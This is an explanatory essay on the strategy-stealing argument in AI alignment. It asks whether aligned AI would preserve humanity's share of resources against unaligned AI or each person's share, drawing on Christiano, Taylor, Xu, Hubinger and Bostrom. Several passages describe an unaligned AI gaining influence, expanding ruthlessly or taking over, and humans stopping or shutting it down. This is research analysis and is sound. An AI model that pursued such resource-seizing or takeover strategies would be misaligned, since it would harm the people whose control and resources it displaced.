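# Does aligned AI preserve humanity's share of resources, or each person's?

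## What it means to keep a proportional share

AI alignment research studies how to build AI systems that try to do what people want. Some researchers in the field argue that if people have such systems working for them, humans will keep their present share of the world's resources, even in competition with AI systems that no human controls. This is usually called the strategy-stealing argument, after alignment researcher Paul Christiano's 2019 post *The strategy-stealing assumption*.

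The argument's conclusion can mean either that humanity as a whole keeps its fraction of resources, however people divide it among themselves, or that each person, firm or nation keeps its own fraction. Suppose, for example, that the world's resources come to 100 units. A rogue AI, which pursues its own goals and works for no human, holds 1 unit. Three people hold the rest: A has 70, B has 25 and C has 4.

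### Shares and amounts

A proportional share is the fraction of a total that a holder (a person, firm, nation or group) controls. If C holds 4 of the world's 100 units, C's share is 4%. If everyone's holdings then grow tenfold, C has 40 units out of 1,000, which is ten times as much but still 4%. A holder's share stays constant exactly when its holdings grow at the same rate as the total. If they grow more slowly, the holder gets richer but its share falls. For example, if C's 4 units become 10 while the total reaches 1,000, C has two and a half times as much as before but only 1% of the total.

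Unequal growth rates have already shifted wealth shares. According to the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026* (2026), the wealth of billionaires and centi-millionaires has grown by about 8% a year since the 1990s, nearly twice the rate for the poorer half of the world's population. The poorer half made modest gains, but the richest 0.001%, fewer than 60,000 people, raised their share of the world's wealth from almost 4% in 1995 to more than 6%. Differences in growth rates compound. Wealth that grows at 8% a year takes about 18 years to double relative to wealth that grows at 4%.

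Economists often summarize a distribution with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one holder has everything. A World Bank handbook, *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, defines it as the average difference between every possible pair of people, divided by twice the mean. The average counts each pair in both orders and includes each person paired with themselves. Among A, B and C the differences are 45, 66 and 21. Counted twice they add up to 264, and the average over nine pairings is 29.3. The mean holding is 33, so the Gini coefficient is 29.3 divided by 66, or about 0.44. If everyone's holdings grow tenfold, the differences and the mean do too, so the coefficient stays at 0.44.

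Whether inequality stayed the same in that case depends partly on how inequality is defined. *The evolution of global inequality* (Bosmans, Decancq and Decoster, 2011) distinguishes a relative view, on which inequality is unchanged when everyone's holdings grow by the same proportion, from an absolute view, on which it is unchanged only when everyone gains the same amount. On the absolute view, tenfold growth makes the example much more unequal, because the gap between A and C widens from 66 units to 660. Arguments about who keeps what share of the future use the relative view, mostly implicitly.

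For many purposes the amount matters more than the share. Food, medicine and housing get easier to afford as C gets richer, whatever happens to A. The share matters for things that nobody can make more of. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism* gives land on Earth and authentic old artworks as examples of goods whose price would rise sharply in a vastly richer world. The share also matters for influence over joint decisions. For example, if every campaign budget in an election grows tenfold, no donor gains more influence.

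### What the share is a share of

The 100 units could stand for wealth, which is what people own, or for income, which is what they receive in a year. Wealth is distributed more unequally than income. The World Inequality Lab estimates that the richest tenth of the world's people own three-quarters of the wealth, while the poorer half own 2%. The top tenth by income receive somewhat more than half of all income, and the bottom half receive a little under 10%. People who own almost nothing can still earn wages, so someone in C's position might hold 4% of the wealth but receive much more than 4% of the income. Keeping one's share of wealth therefore doesn't guarantee keeping one's share of income.

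Christiano's argument concerns something broader than either, which he calls "flexible influence", meaning resources and power whose use the holder can decide later. This includes money and control over the organisations that make it. In the discussion under his post, he contrasted two things a user might want from an AI system. The narrower one is for it to start a car company, because car companies are said to be profitable. The other is for it to make the user money and ensure that the user keeps control of the company and its profits or, better still, to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". By this measure, a person whose AI system multiplied their fortune, but who could no longer direct how anyone used it, would have lost most of their flexible influence.

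Flexible influence is useful to measure because people can gather it before they know what they want it for. But it is only a means, and humanity could hold 99% of it and use it badly. In the same discussion, the commenter Wei Dai complained that people, himself included, conflate a claim about influence with the stronger claim that humans who capture that influence will also get a future they are content with.

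### Aligned with whom

These arguments rely on the definition of alignment in Christiano's earlier post *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), which calls an AI aligned with an operator H when it is trying to do what H wants it to do. The definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or skill. In Christiano's example, an assistant believes that H likes apples and goes out to buy some, but H prefers oranges. The assistant has made a mistake but is still aligned. The definition also doesn't require H's wishes to be good. Christiano separates the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing from the problem of working out which thing is right.

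So "aligned" is incomplete unless we name the operator. If A, B and C each have their own AI system, A's system is aligned with A, and A may want B's 25 units. Three perfectly aligned systems can then work against one another, as three loyal lawyers can. An operator can also be a firm or a government. An AI aligned with humanity as a whole is harder to define, since it would need a single H whose wants are humanity's wants, and Christiano considered the phrase "what H wants" troublesome even for one person.

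Paying for an AI system does not automatically make someone its operator, either. Alexander observes that an AI company always has an interest in telling its systems to obey the company, and a government has the same interest in telling them to obey the government. If C rents a system with such instructions, it will work for C until C's interests conflict with those of the company or the government. Anyone who assumes that everyone has aligned AI is assuming that C's system would stay on C's side in such a conflict.

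### The strategy-stealing assumption

The strategy-stealing assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size (best understood as having similar resources) could do something that gains them about as much flexible influence. Suppose the AI finds a way to turn 1 unit of resources into 3 within a year. The assumption implies that people with 1 unit, helped by their own AI systems, have some comparably good way to use it, though not necessarily the same one.

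In his comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai said that the "stealing" in "strategy-stealing assumption" makes some readers think of literal theft. He added that "assumption" suggests a settled premise, when Christiano seemed to be recommending the goal of making the statement true. Christiano replied that he had meant a premise for use in arguments of the form "if strategy-stealing holds, this way of building AI leads to an acceptable outcome". He agreed that the research goal could use its own name.

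The term "strategy-stealing" comes from the theory of two-player games. *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (Bodwin and Grossman, 2019) traces it to John Nash's proof about Hex, a game in which two players take turns colouring hexagons on a symmetric board and each tries to join a different pair of opposite sides. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could then colour any hexagon, pretend to be the second player, and follow that strategy, since an extra hexagon never does any harm. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible. So the second player has no such strategy, and because Hex cannot end in a draw, the first player must be able to force a win. The first player doesn't actually copy anything, because the "stolen" strategy doesn't exist, and the proof doesn't show how to play. Bodwin and Grossman showed that finding a good opening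 move can be extremely hard even when a proof of this kind guarantees that there is one. For two general classes of such games, the task is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory.

Competition for the world's resources resembles Hex only loosely, because it has many players who all act at once and who end up with fractions of a total rather than a win or a loss. Christiano therefore uses different mathematics, from Jessica Taylor's post *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In her set-up, each of *n* players chooses an action and then receives a share of zero or more, with all the shares adding up to one. The game is symmetric if swapping two players, together with their actions, swaps what they receive, so that a player's share depends on the actions and not on who took them. A coalition is a set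 of players who choose their actions together. Taylor proved that a large enough coalition that knows the others' strategies can expect a share about as large as its fraction of the players. The symmetry carries over from Hex, in that any option open to one side is also open to the other.

### Two readings of the same conclusion

Writers on the subject have no standard terms for distinguishing humanity's share from each person's. They refer to humans, groups, coalitions, owners or values, and often don't specify whose share they mean.

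On the *collective reading*, humans together keep their share relative to AI systems, even if the division among humans changes. On the *individual reading*, each holder keeps its own share.

Some decades later in the same example, the total may have grown enormously, so the figures below are percentages of the total at that time. In all three later worlds, the rogue AI still has 1%.

| Later world | Rogue AI | A | B | C | Humanity | Gini coefficient among A, B and C |
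|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (i) Unchanged | 1 | 70 | 25 | 4 | 99 | 0.44 |
| (ii) One owner | 1 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 99 | 0.67 |
| (iii) Equal | 1 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 99 | 0 |

The collective reading is true in every row because humanity always has 99%. The individual reading is true only in the unchanged world. In the one-owner world, B and C have lost everything to A. (The Gini coefficient there is 0.67, the highest possible value among three people; it can get close to 1 only in large populations.) In the equal world, A's share has dropped by more than half, but if the total has grown tenfold, A is still far richer than before, with 330 units instead of 70.

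If every person keeps their own share, humanity keeps its total share, because the individual shares add up to the same amount as before. But humanity can keep its total share without every person keeping their own, as the second and third rows show.

The individual reading also depends on whether we count people, countries or firms as the holders. Suppose that A and C are citizens of one country and B of another. If A acquires everything C owns, the first country still has 74%. Both countries have kept their shares, but C has nothing. Similarly, a firm can keep its share of the world's resources while its ownership passes from many small shareholders to a single large one.

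### Why the choice of reading matters

Critics object that if everyone kept their share, today's inequality would be fixed in place. Alexander sets out this objection in a response to an essay on the blog No Set Gauge. Once AI systems do all the work, including founding companies, nobody can move up by taking a job or starting a business. Everyone also has access to about equally good AI investment advisers, so everyone's existing capital grows at the same rate, and the distribution of wealth stays roughly where it was however fast the economy expands. Inequality could also increase in the years just before that point, if shares in AI companies rise by orders of magnitude and create a new class of billionaires or trillionaires who then stay at the top permanently.

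This complaint is more about shares than amounts. The No Set Gauge essay, as Alexander quotes it, compares the best case to a far richer, more unequal and more static Norway, where everyone lives well but there is no social mobility. C might be very comfortable there on 4%. Alexander doubts this outcome, partly because he thinks voters would quite likely tax down the largest fortunes.

Entrenchment, which the critics fear, can mean that a distribution has stopped changing or that people can no longer change it. The mechanism Alexander describes, with equal advisers and equal returns, leads to the unchanged world if A, B and C also save at the same rate. If strategy-stealing arguments support the individual reading, they imply the outcome the critics object to, in which the shares stay at 70, 25 and 4 indefinitely. If the arguments support only the collective reading, they are compatible with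 all three rows of the table, including the equal one, and the critics need another reason to expect the first.

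## The collective reading: humanity keeps its share against AI systems

On the collective reading, all that matters is how much humans hold together and how much AI systems outside human control hold. Christiano's 2019 post gives the best-known argument for this reading. As in the example above, humans start with 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI with 1%. Christiano writes that we might then hope that, on average across the ways events could turn out, at least 99% of the universe's resources end up serving things that humans like.

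### From 99% today to 99% later

We can reach his conclusion by dividing the human holdings among 99 groups with 1 unit each, the same amount the AI has. The groups are equal in resources, not in number of people, so A's holdings make up 70 of them, B's 25 and C's 4. By the strategy-stealing assumption, each group can use its unit to gain influence about as effectively as the unaligned AI can. The 100 contestants then have the same resources and equally good options, so each can expect an equal share of the total, or 1%, and the 99 human groups together can expect 99%.

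The speed of growth does not affect this. If the AI can triple its holdings in a year, so can each group, and their shares stay the same. The AI's intelligence does not affect it either, provided that every group has an equally capable AI aligned with that group. Christiano considers failure to build such systems the most important way the assumption could fail. He points out that if every smart AI inevitably wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building a very smart AI would be a good plan for someone who wants paperclips and a bad one for everybody else.

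Christiano finds the assumption most plausible for ordinary ways of gathering resources. An aligned AI can trade and invest exactly as an unaligned one would, and put the money in a different bank account. In the discussion under the post, he explained that he pictured the aligned AI finding a strategy by whatever procedure the unaligned AI had used, rather than observing the strategy and copying it. Wei Dai suggested that "strategy matching" would be a better name for this.

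A group can sometimes gain influence for its values by helping other people who share them. A rival can copy this kind of strategy only if its own values are at least as common. Christiano concludes that a majority can steal strategies from a minority, but not the reverse. This restriction doesn't disadvantage humanity as a whole while humans hold 99 units out of 100.

### Taylor's theorem

The mathematics behind the argument is Taylor's. It concerns the symmetric games introduced earlier, called unit-sum games because the players' shares add up to one. The shares may also depend on some fact about the world, *x*, which the players may not know. A coalition's policy is a probability distribution over the combinations of actions that its members could take. Her Theorem 2 is as follows, for any whole number *k* greater than 1:

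*In a symmetric unit-sum game, if a coalition has at least (k−1)/k of the players, then, given the policies of the other coalitions, it has a policy that secures it at least (k−1)/k of the shares in expectation, whatever the value of x.*

Her proof constructs the policy. It treats everyone outside the coalition as one opposing coalition with *m* members. The opponents make up at most 1/*k* of the players, so the large coalition has at least *k*−1 times as many members as they do. It can therefore form *k*−1 teams of *m* players, perhaps with some players left over. Each team follows the opponents' policy but makes its own random draws, and the leftover players can take any actions. Counting the opponents, *k* teams of equal size now follow the same policy independently. Because the game is symmetric, they all have the same expected share, which is at most 1/*k* because together they can't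 receive more than the whole. The opponents are one of these teams, so the large coalition receives at least (*k*−1)/*k*.

For *k* = 100, the theorem applies to a coalition with at least 99% of the players. In the simplest case, 99 humans face one AI, and each human picks an action with the same probabilities as the AI. If every player expects the same share, that share is 1%, and the humans together expect 99%. If there are 1,000 players and the AI controls 10 of them, the humans form 99 teams of ten and again expect 99%.

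The numbers don't have to divide evenly. If the AI controls only 7 of the 1,000 players, 99 teams of seven use up 693 of the 993 humans and leave 300 over. The guarantee is still 99%, but choosing *k* = 142 gives 141 teams, with six people left over, and raises the guarantee to 141/142, or about 99.3%. Rounding matters more for smaller majorities. A coalition with 60% of the players falls short of two-thirds, so the theorem guarantees it only half of the shares, and Stuart Armstrong found a game in which such a coalition gets less than 60%.

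Splitting into teams can help a united humanity keep its share, as an invented game shows. All the world's ore lies either in the north or in the south, and nobody knows which. Each of 100 players picks one of the two, and those who pick correctly split the ore equally. If nobody picks correctly, all 100 split it. The AI picks north with a probability of 70%. If each of the 99 humans independently chooses with the same odds, every player's expected share is exactly 1%, wherever the ore is. But if the humans make one draw with those odds and all follow it, there is a 21% chance that the AI alone picks correctly and takes everything, and its expected share rises to about 22%.

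Using independent teams also addresses the risk of spying. Taylor observed that a small coalition could probably spy on a large one more easily than the other way round, so a plan that relied on all humans sharing a secret would be fragile. In her proof, people share random draws only within teams as small as the opposing coalition, so humanity needs no more internal coordination than its opponent has.

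However, the coalition has to know its opponents' policy, and in the real world a good move depends on one's circumstances. A plan to mine a nearby hill is useless to someone who lives beside a lake. Taylor therefore suggested treating an action as a rule for turning one's circumstances into a plan, but admitted that it isn't obvious how to infer that rule from a rival's behavior. She also presented symmetry as an assumption of the theorem rather than a finding about the world. Christiano assumes, roughly, that competition for influence is symmetric enough for the same arithmetic to apply.

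### Why Christiano cares about relative influence

Christiano focuses on humanity's share of resources, even though humanity with 50% of a vast total would be richer than it is now, because he is concerned with the very long run. He thinks the outcome then depends mainly on which outcomes are achievable and on how much weight different preferences carry in choosing among them.

Christiano argues that people today can do little about what is achievable, because that depends mostly on facts about distant stars. Colonising space sooner would bring more resources within reach, but present decisions change the date by decades, while the relevant astronomical events take billions of years. A 50-year delay is one part in 20 million of a billion years. He also expects groups with different preferences to reach efficient outcomes, meaning ones that no change could improve for everybody, although he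 concedes that this isn't obvious and that bargaining can fail. If he is right, then apart from causing or preventing extinction, people can mainly affect how much weight each set of preferences has. Those weights are relative, like the influence of donors in an election.

This would be bad news if humane values made it harder to gather resources. In an earlier essay, *Why might the future be good?* (2013), Christiano had argued that they need not. Suppose one person wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of himself. The first would be foolish to start making people happy at once while the second expanded unchecked. She would instead gather resources as he does, or work with others to stop him, and spend her share on happiness later. Anyone who cares about the distant future has the same reasons to survive and accumulate resources, whatever they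 want that future to contain. Competition would then favour patience, but it would not systematically favour selfish goals over generous ones.

Christiano acknowledged that history doesn't look much like this. Animals act on short-term drives rather than planning for distant goals. People plan further ahead but can't reliably pass on their values, because their children develop their own. Christiano expected both constraints to be weaker for machines, since their makers could choose the machines' values and build them to plan. In the comments, a reader asked why far-sighted systems should outcompete others. Christiano replied that a rival that couldn't reason about the future would be weak in the long run, unless it gained an irreversible advantage, for example by killing everyone else. Another comment raised the possibility that the far-sighted systems humans can build in time will be too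 inefficient to survive the competition.

The second doubt is harder to dismiss because the argument from patience describes where competition leads eventually, but humanity also has to keep its share through the transition. Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways during a shift to machine intelligence. He put the chance that people would handle this above 50%, but not as high as 90%.

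### Starting from all the power

Another version of the argument, from Mark Xu's blog essay *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, starts earlier, when humans still control everything. Xu, who works at the Alignment Research Center, defines power roughly as flexible influence over the future. Humanity has 100% of it now and would have about 0% after an AI takeover, and Xu asks how that loss could happen.

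Humans would first have to hand over some power that they couldn't get back. Xu compares this to investing in a Ponzi scheme and being unable to withdraw your money. That alone is not ruinous, because someone who loses half their money still has the other half. Similarly, if humanity permanently gave up half its power, it could achieve only half of the future's potential value, which would be a great loss but not, in Xu's view, an existential catastrophe.

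For humanity's share to shrink to almost nothing, the AI would also have to multiply its power faster than humans multiply theirs. Suppose you have $100 and accidentally give $50 to a rival investment firm. If the rival triples its money every year and you only double yours, then after ten years you have $51,200 and the rival has almost $3 million. You are about a thousand times richer than you were just after the mistake, but your share of the combined wealth has dropped from 50% to less than 2% and is still falling.

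Strategy-stealing would prevent this. Xu imagines a hedge fund with $1 million that accidentally gives $100,000 to a competitor. It splits the remaining $900,000 among nine smaller funds, each as large as the competitor, and each invests as the competitor does. They can expect about the same returns, so together they keep 90% of the money. Similarly, if humanity loses 10% of its power to an AI, it can divide the rest into nine parts and use each part as the AI uses its own. If the AI then uses its tenth to make paperclips, that tenth of humanity's influence is wasted, but humanity keeps the other nine tenths.

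This does not protect humanity from repeating the mistake. If it gave away a tenth of its remaining power each time, seven such mistakes would leave it with 48% of its original power, even if it matched every rival perfectly in between. In the comments on his 2019 post, Christiano said he was particularly worried about people giving resources to some unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

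Xu names two further difficulties. Humans may not understand what the AI is doing, just as a hedge fund may not know what a secretive competitor is doing. Or they may understand it but lack the skill to do it themselves, like a fund that knows its competitor has trained a machine learning model but has no engineers to train its own. Detailed knowledge can make up for a lack of skill. A fund with the competitor's source code and data could run the same process without good engineers, while a highly skilled fund might need no more instruction than to make as much money as possible. Xu sees research into how AI systems work internally as a way for humans to learn strategies in enough detail to use them. In Christiano's version, aligned AI systems find good strategies for themselves, so secrecy is less of an obstacle and the outcome depends mainly on how capable those systems are.

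### How good the approximation has to be

Christiano doesn't think the strategy-stealing assumption is strictly true. He admits there is no clean argument for it and lists eleven ways it could fail. But he thinks it is a good enough approximation that people can basically act as if it were true, and then examine the possible failures one at a time.

The collective reading gives alignment researchers a more modest target. They need to build AI systems that let their operators gain flexible influence about as well as an unaligned AI could. These systems don't have to be able to identify what a good future looks like or defeat every rival.

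Xu's investment example suggests how close the approximation has to be. An advantage that an unaligned AI can use only once does limited damage. If the AI doubles its 1 unit while humans stay at 99, it has about 2% of the new total, and it keeps that share if both sides then grow at the same rate. But even a tiny lasting advantage in growth eventually gives the AI nearly everything. If its holdings grow 1% a year relative to humanity's, it catches up after about 460 years, which is very short compared with the periods Christiano has in mind. Humanity can therefore keep most of its share if it starts somewhat worse placed, but not if it grows permanently more slowly, unless it has some other way to hold the AI back.

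### Stopping a minority

Christiano believes they do have another way. He says at the end of the post that a large coalition of humans isn't limited to strategy-stealing, because "a majority can simply stop a minority from doing something bad". If the unaligned AI discovers a profitable but ruthless way to expand, people with 99% of the resources can outlaw the method, seize the computers the AI runs on or refuse to trade with it, so they don't all need to become equally ruthless.

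He suggests two uses for this power elsewhere in the post. An AI that cares only about the distant future might save everything it earns, while people also want to spend money on their lives. The majority could make up the difference by taxing savers. And if some actors got ahead by acquiring resources unscrupulously, the majority could agree to crush them.

Humans could also end up with more by stopping the AI than by matching it. If an AI holds 1% of resources, humans can expect to keep 99% by matching it, but they might recover the last 1% too by shutting it down. Similarly, Taylor's Theorem 1 describes symmetric games in which any majority can take almost everything.

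Stopping an AI requires coordination that matching it does not. In the strategy-stealing argument, the 99 groups can each act alone without communicating. To stop an AI, people must notice what it is doing, agree that it is dangerous and act before it does something they can't undo. They would have little chance to do so if a hidden AI were preparing a single decisive attack. But where people have time to respond, the option of stopping the AI makes the conclusion that humanity collectively keeps its share considerably more robust, because it can work even when the AI has a strategy that no human group is able or willing to match.

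Humans could also use the same power against each other. In the example, A holds 70 units and could try to stop B and C, just as humanity could stop the rogue AI. If A succeeded, humanity's share against AI systems would not change.

### Who among humans holds what

The collective position leaves open how humans divide their share because it was developed to address a different worry, that AI systems will push humans out altogether. Taylor's theorem gives a lower limit for the coalition's total, and it holds whether the members split that total equally, give it all to one of them or fight over it. Xu's essay treats humanity as a single investor throughout.

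Christiano suggests that if humans find it hard to run joint ventures as efficiently as a coalition of AI systems with easily stated goals, they could hold lotteries to concentrate influence. Suppose B and C pool their 29 units and draw lots, with B having a 25 in 29 chance of winning and C a 4 in 29 chance. Each has the same expected holding as before, but one ends up with all 29 units and the other with none, while humanity's total stays at 99. Christiano also mentions gentler arrangements, such as dividing a coalition's gains equitably, which are also compatible with the collective conclusion.

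Christiano's 2013 essay helps explain why he could be relaxed about this. He expected people's long-term values to turn out fairly similar after reflection, partly because people tend to be more public-spirited about the far future than about their own affairs. He cautioned that most of the people he had in mind were academics and intellectuals. He guessed that, with successful bargaining, a future shaped by the mixture of humanity's long-term interests would be worse by his own standards than one shaped by his own values, perhaps by a factor of 10 but probably not by a factor of 1,000. On this view, losing influence to other humans matters much less than losing it to an AI whose goal is to make paperclips.

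But that estimate assumes a mixture. If A ends up with all 99 human units, the future depends on what A wants, and there is nobody left to bargain with. The essay also gives Christiano's view that people with explicitly altruistic aims would create most of the future's value, as he judges it, even if they controlled only 1% of the resources. So if C is the altruist in the example and C's 4 units pass to A, humanity could keep its entire share and still lose most of the value Christiano hoped for.

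## The individual reading: each person, firm or nation keeps its own share

If C's 4 units pass to A, humanity keeps its share but C does not. The claim that people with aligned AI keep their shares is then false on the individual reading.

The individual reading can be a prediction that the division of resources among humans will persist once machines do the work, or an aim that AI systems should not change that division. Neither implies the other. Someone might expect today's fortunes to last indefinitely and think this would be terrible, or want to protect everyone's holdings but expect to fail.

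### Why old fortunes faded

Anyone who makes the prediction has to explain why shares would last in future when they haven't in the past. Christiano (2014), in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, observed that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago seems to have had little effect on today's world. More precisely, its effect was unpredictable, so a landowner in the year 1000 who cared about the 21st century couldn't have expected to influence it much by acquiring more land. Christiano thought there was a good chance that AI would change this. He stressed that this was a forecast, not a claim about what ought to happen.

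He begins with a model he calls naive, in which people use their resources to produce more, and whoever controls the old resources controls the new ones. If everyone reinvests everything, total resources grow and nobody's share changes. If some people spend part of their resources instead, their share gradually falls until very patient people own almost everything, and then shares stop changing.

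Historically, people, firms and nations have not generally kept their shares of resources. Christiano thinks this is mainly because people are the world's most important resource and nobody can control the next generation. Children form their own values. Suppose each heir to a fortune has an 80% chance of sharing the previous owner's aims. Over 33 generations, or about a thousand years, the chance that every heir does is less than one in a thousand. Owners also die, and it is hard to find managers who want exactly what the owner wanted.

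Wages also reduce old fortunes' share of the world's capital. Christiano assumes that owners of capital receive about 30% of the world's output and workers receive most of the rest, so someone with 1% of the capital gets only 0.3% of the output. Suppose this person has no wages and saves the same fraction of their income as everyone else. By the time the world's capital has grown tenfold, their share of it has dropped from 1% to about 0.2%, even if they never made a bad investment. If their income did keep pace, Christiano expects governments would probably tax it heavily or confiscate it.

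### How machines could fix the division in place

Christiano then imagines a world in which cheap machine intelligence has pushed human wages below subsistence. People still make decisions about what they own, but nobody needs their labour. Someone with 1% of the world's resources owns about 1% of the machines, and so receives about 1% of what machine labour earns and 1% of the return on everything else. Wages no longer dilute that share, so a holder who saves like everyone else stays at 1%.

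Losses through inheritance may also end. Owners, or earlier machines, could probably determine the values of new machines directly. If each replacement had a 99.9% chance of keeping its predecessor's aims, the original aims would have a 97% chance of lasting through 33 replacements. An owner could also appoint a machine manager with exactly the right values and keep it, or copies of it, in the job indefinitely.

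The remaining threat to an owner's share is taxation. Christiano suggests that machines able to argue as persuasively as humans may win political representation in at least some states. If 1% of them share an owner's values, there is no particular reason to expect politics to erode the influence of those values. This seems the weakest step in the argument, because it depends on states giving political weight to machines whose values their owners chose, and humans can still tax large fortunes in states where only they vote.

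He also considers the objection that owners never capture all the value they create, because some of it goes to whoever happens to be in the right place. He answers that machines can search for lucky opportunities too. Someone with 1% of the resources can own 1% of the machines searching, and so can expect to get 1% of the windfalls.

Christiano concludes that machine intelligence may bring a "substantial crystallization of influence", which he finds plausible but far from certain. However, the crystallized distribution would be the one shortly after human-level AI arrives, which may not resemble today's. He warns that influence could shift considerably during the transition, perhaps largely to machines with alien values. So even if he is right, C may keep whatever share C has when the transition ends, which may not be 4%.

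No one needs to fall behind for lack of a good strategy, either. Christiano argued in 2019 that an aligned AI can invest as an unaligned one would and keep the proceeds for its owner. This applies equally well when the rival is another person's AI. If A's AI finds a profitable kind of investment, C's AI can invest in the same way for C.

C wouldn't need to be good at anything for this to work. Joe Carlsmith, in his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, separates labour from the values that direct it and from the things people value. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the parents supply the values, the guard supplies the labour, and the children are what the parents value. Carlsmith thinks biological humans will eventually be hopelessly uncompetitive at nearly all work, but that human values could still compete if AI systems did the labour. He describes a common vision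 in which everyone has an AI assistant that earns money and fights on its owner's behalf, then brings back resources for the owner to use. He calls this vision weird and problematic in many ways.

### Whether ownership would carry over

This reading assumes that people will still own things after the transition. *On owning galaxies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that they probably won't, because property depends on someone with enough power to enforce it, and very capable AI would overturn the present balance of power. The essay also argues that there is no reason why an AI that cared about humanity's interests would preserve the arbitrary distribution of wealth that existed when it was built.

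Scott Alexander replied in the comments that this describes only one kind of alignment, a very difficult kind that mainstream researchers aren't working on. He thinks there is a strong possibility that AI systems will instead follow developers' specifications that require them to serve their users well, obey national law and defer to some sort of corporate board. Present institutions could then evolve gradually, and money could keep its value. The company leaders and policymakers in charge would be rich and have a stake in the existing order, and nobody would have much time to replace it. Another commenter objected that new elites often overthrow old ones during technological transitions.

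Alexander defended the survival of property only as one of many possible scenarios. But his reply shows that the prediction depends on a particular kind of alignment. An AI that serves each user within the law tends to preserve who owns what, while one that pursues the good of humanity as a whole might redistribute everything.

### Why people might want to keep their shares

The aim appeals most obviously to people who fear that others will take what they have. C could lose everything in an AI takeover, but would be no better off if A or a government took the 4 units instead.

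Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describe how this could happen without any rogue AI. Regimes have historically needed the support of wider elites or the public. Automated security and surveillance might remove that need, and a regime's members could then take more of the country's output for themselves. Alternatively, whoever first controlled a superintelligent AI might gain a large enough lead to determine the whole future.

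Bostrom and colleagues distinguish between *concentration*, in which wealth or influence becomes more unequal, and *permutation*, in which people's future positions become less correlated with their present ones. It would be concentration if A took everything, and a drastic permutation if A and C swapped places, even though the Gini coefficient would stay at 0.44. They claim only that extreme versions of both are more likely during a machine intelligence revolution than at other times. People who dislike such shifts because of a moral theory, such as the social contract, or because they expect to lose from them therefore have reason to want what Bostrom and colleagues call "continuity".

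Continuity is a looser requirement than the individual reading. Suppose A drops from 70 to 50 while B rises to 30 and C to 19. Wealth is less concentrated, everyone keeps their rank, and the correlation between old and new holdings is 0.999. This would pass Bostrom and colleagues' test, although none of the three has kept their share.

The paper also gives a reason to care about actual shares rather than expected ones. In some permutations, each person's expected wealth equals their present wealth, as in a lottery where people with more tickets have a better chance of winning. C could have an expected share of 4% and still face a 96% chance of ending up with nothing. Most people would dislike this gamble. The paper suggests they would much rather be certain of having power over their own life than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none.

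Investors can reduce such risks by spreading their holdings, but only partly. Many private companies aren't open to outside investors, and by the time a new kind of asset is obviously valuable, much of the gain may be gone. A firm or country may have even fewer options than a person, because it can be heavily committed to one industry and unable to change quickly. Countries can also lose military power in such an upheaval, and Bostrom and colleagues consider this hard to insure against as well.

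### Value-neutrality

Alignment researcher Evan Hubinger's *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* (2019) gives a more exact version of the aim. Hubinger treats an AI system as an objective and an optimization procedure that pursues it. The procedure is value-neutral if giving it to every objective in a set leaves the initial distribution of resources over those objectives unchanged.

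To measure how far a procedure *F* departs from this, Hubinger compares how well each goal *y* does when *F* pursues it with how well it does under a "null policy", which amounts to doing nothing. He then takes the standard deviation of these gains across all the goals:

*N(F)* = standard deviation, over goals *y*, of [*V<sub>y</sub>*(*F*(*y*)) − *V<sub>y</sub>*(nothing)]

Here *V<sub>y</sub>* is the expected future value by the standards of goal *y*, with later value discounted and all goals put into comparable units. *N* is zero if every goal gains the same amount, and it grows as the gains become more unequal.

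For example, suppose three goals each start with 1 unit of resources, and we measure gains in those units. Procedure F helps all three goals equally, but procedure G is better at making money than at making people happy.

| Goal | Gain with F | Gain with G | Final share with F | Final share with G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 10 | 16 | 33% | 52% |
| Family's safety | 10 | 10 | 33% | 33% |
| Other people's happiness | 10 | 4 | 33% | 15% |
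| Standard deviation | 0 | 4.9 | | |

The average gain is 10 in both cases, so an average would not distinguish the two procedures. For this reason, Hubinger replaced the average with the standard deviation when he adapted his formula from attainable utility preservation, a measure of an AI's side effects.

The choice of units matters when goals start with unequal resources. If the three goals began with 70, 25 and 4 units and each gained 10, *N* would still be zero, but the largest share would fall from 71% to 62%. To keep unequal shares constant, a procedure has to produce equal gains *per unit of starting resources*. Hubinger's formula requires comparable units but doesn't specify which units to use.

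Hubinger regarded the formula as a starting point. A commenter on the post pointed out another problem. Some goals, such as building perpetual motion machines, are impossible to advance. If the set includes both impossible goals and achievable ones, such as making paperclips, the gains will vary widely even for a procedure that most people would call neutral.

In *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* (2020), Hubinger compares goals by how much optimization an AI applies to them instead of how much they gain. The measure uses a ranking of all possible policies by how well they serve a goal, with simpler policies given more weight. If random picks from the top fraction *q* of this ranking do as well as the AI, its optimization power for that goal is −log<sub>2</sub> *q*. An AI that matches picks from the top 1/1,024 therefore has 10 bits of power, compared with 4 bits for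 the top sixteenth. A system or training procedure is compatible with strategy-stealing if its power varies little across the goals that people might give it. This measure puts easy and hard goals on the same scale, but it fails for a goal on which all policies score the same, so Hubinger adds a condition to exclude such cases.

### One AI or all the agents in the world

After a comment from Wei Dai, Hubinger acknowledged that he had been switching between two notions of strategy-stealing. One is whether your AI can match the strategies of all the other agents in the world. The other is whether a single AI would favour some values over others if people made many copies of it and put them to work for different values.

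The two notions can give different results. Suppose A and C each have a perfectly value-neutral system, but A's is far more capable. Both systems pass the single-AI test because each serves all goals equally well, but C still can't match A's strategies. Hubinger expected the two notions to give the same result in practice because he thought developers would mostly copy existing AI systems rather than design new ones, making most early advanced systems similar. The single-AI notion therefore supports the individual reading only if people have roughly the same AI.

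### Counting values or counting people

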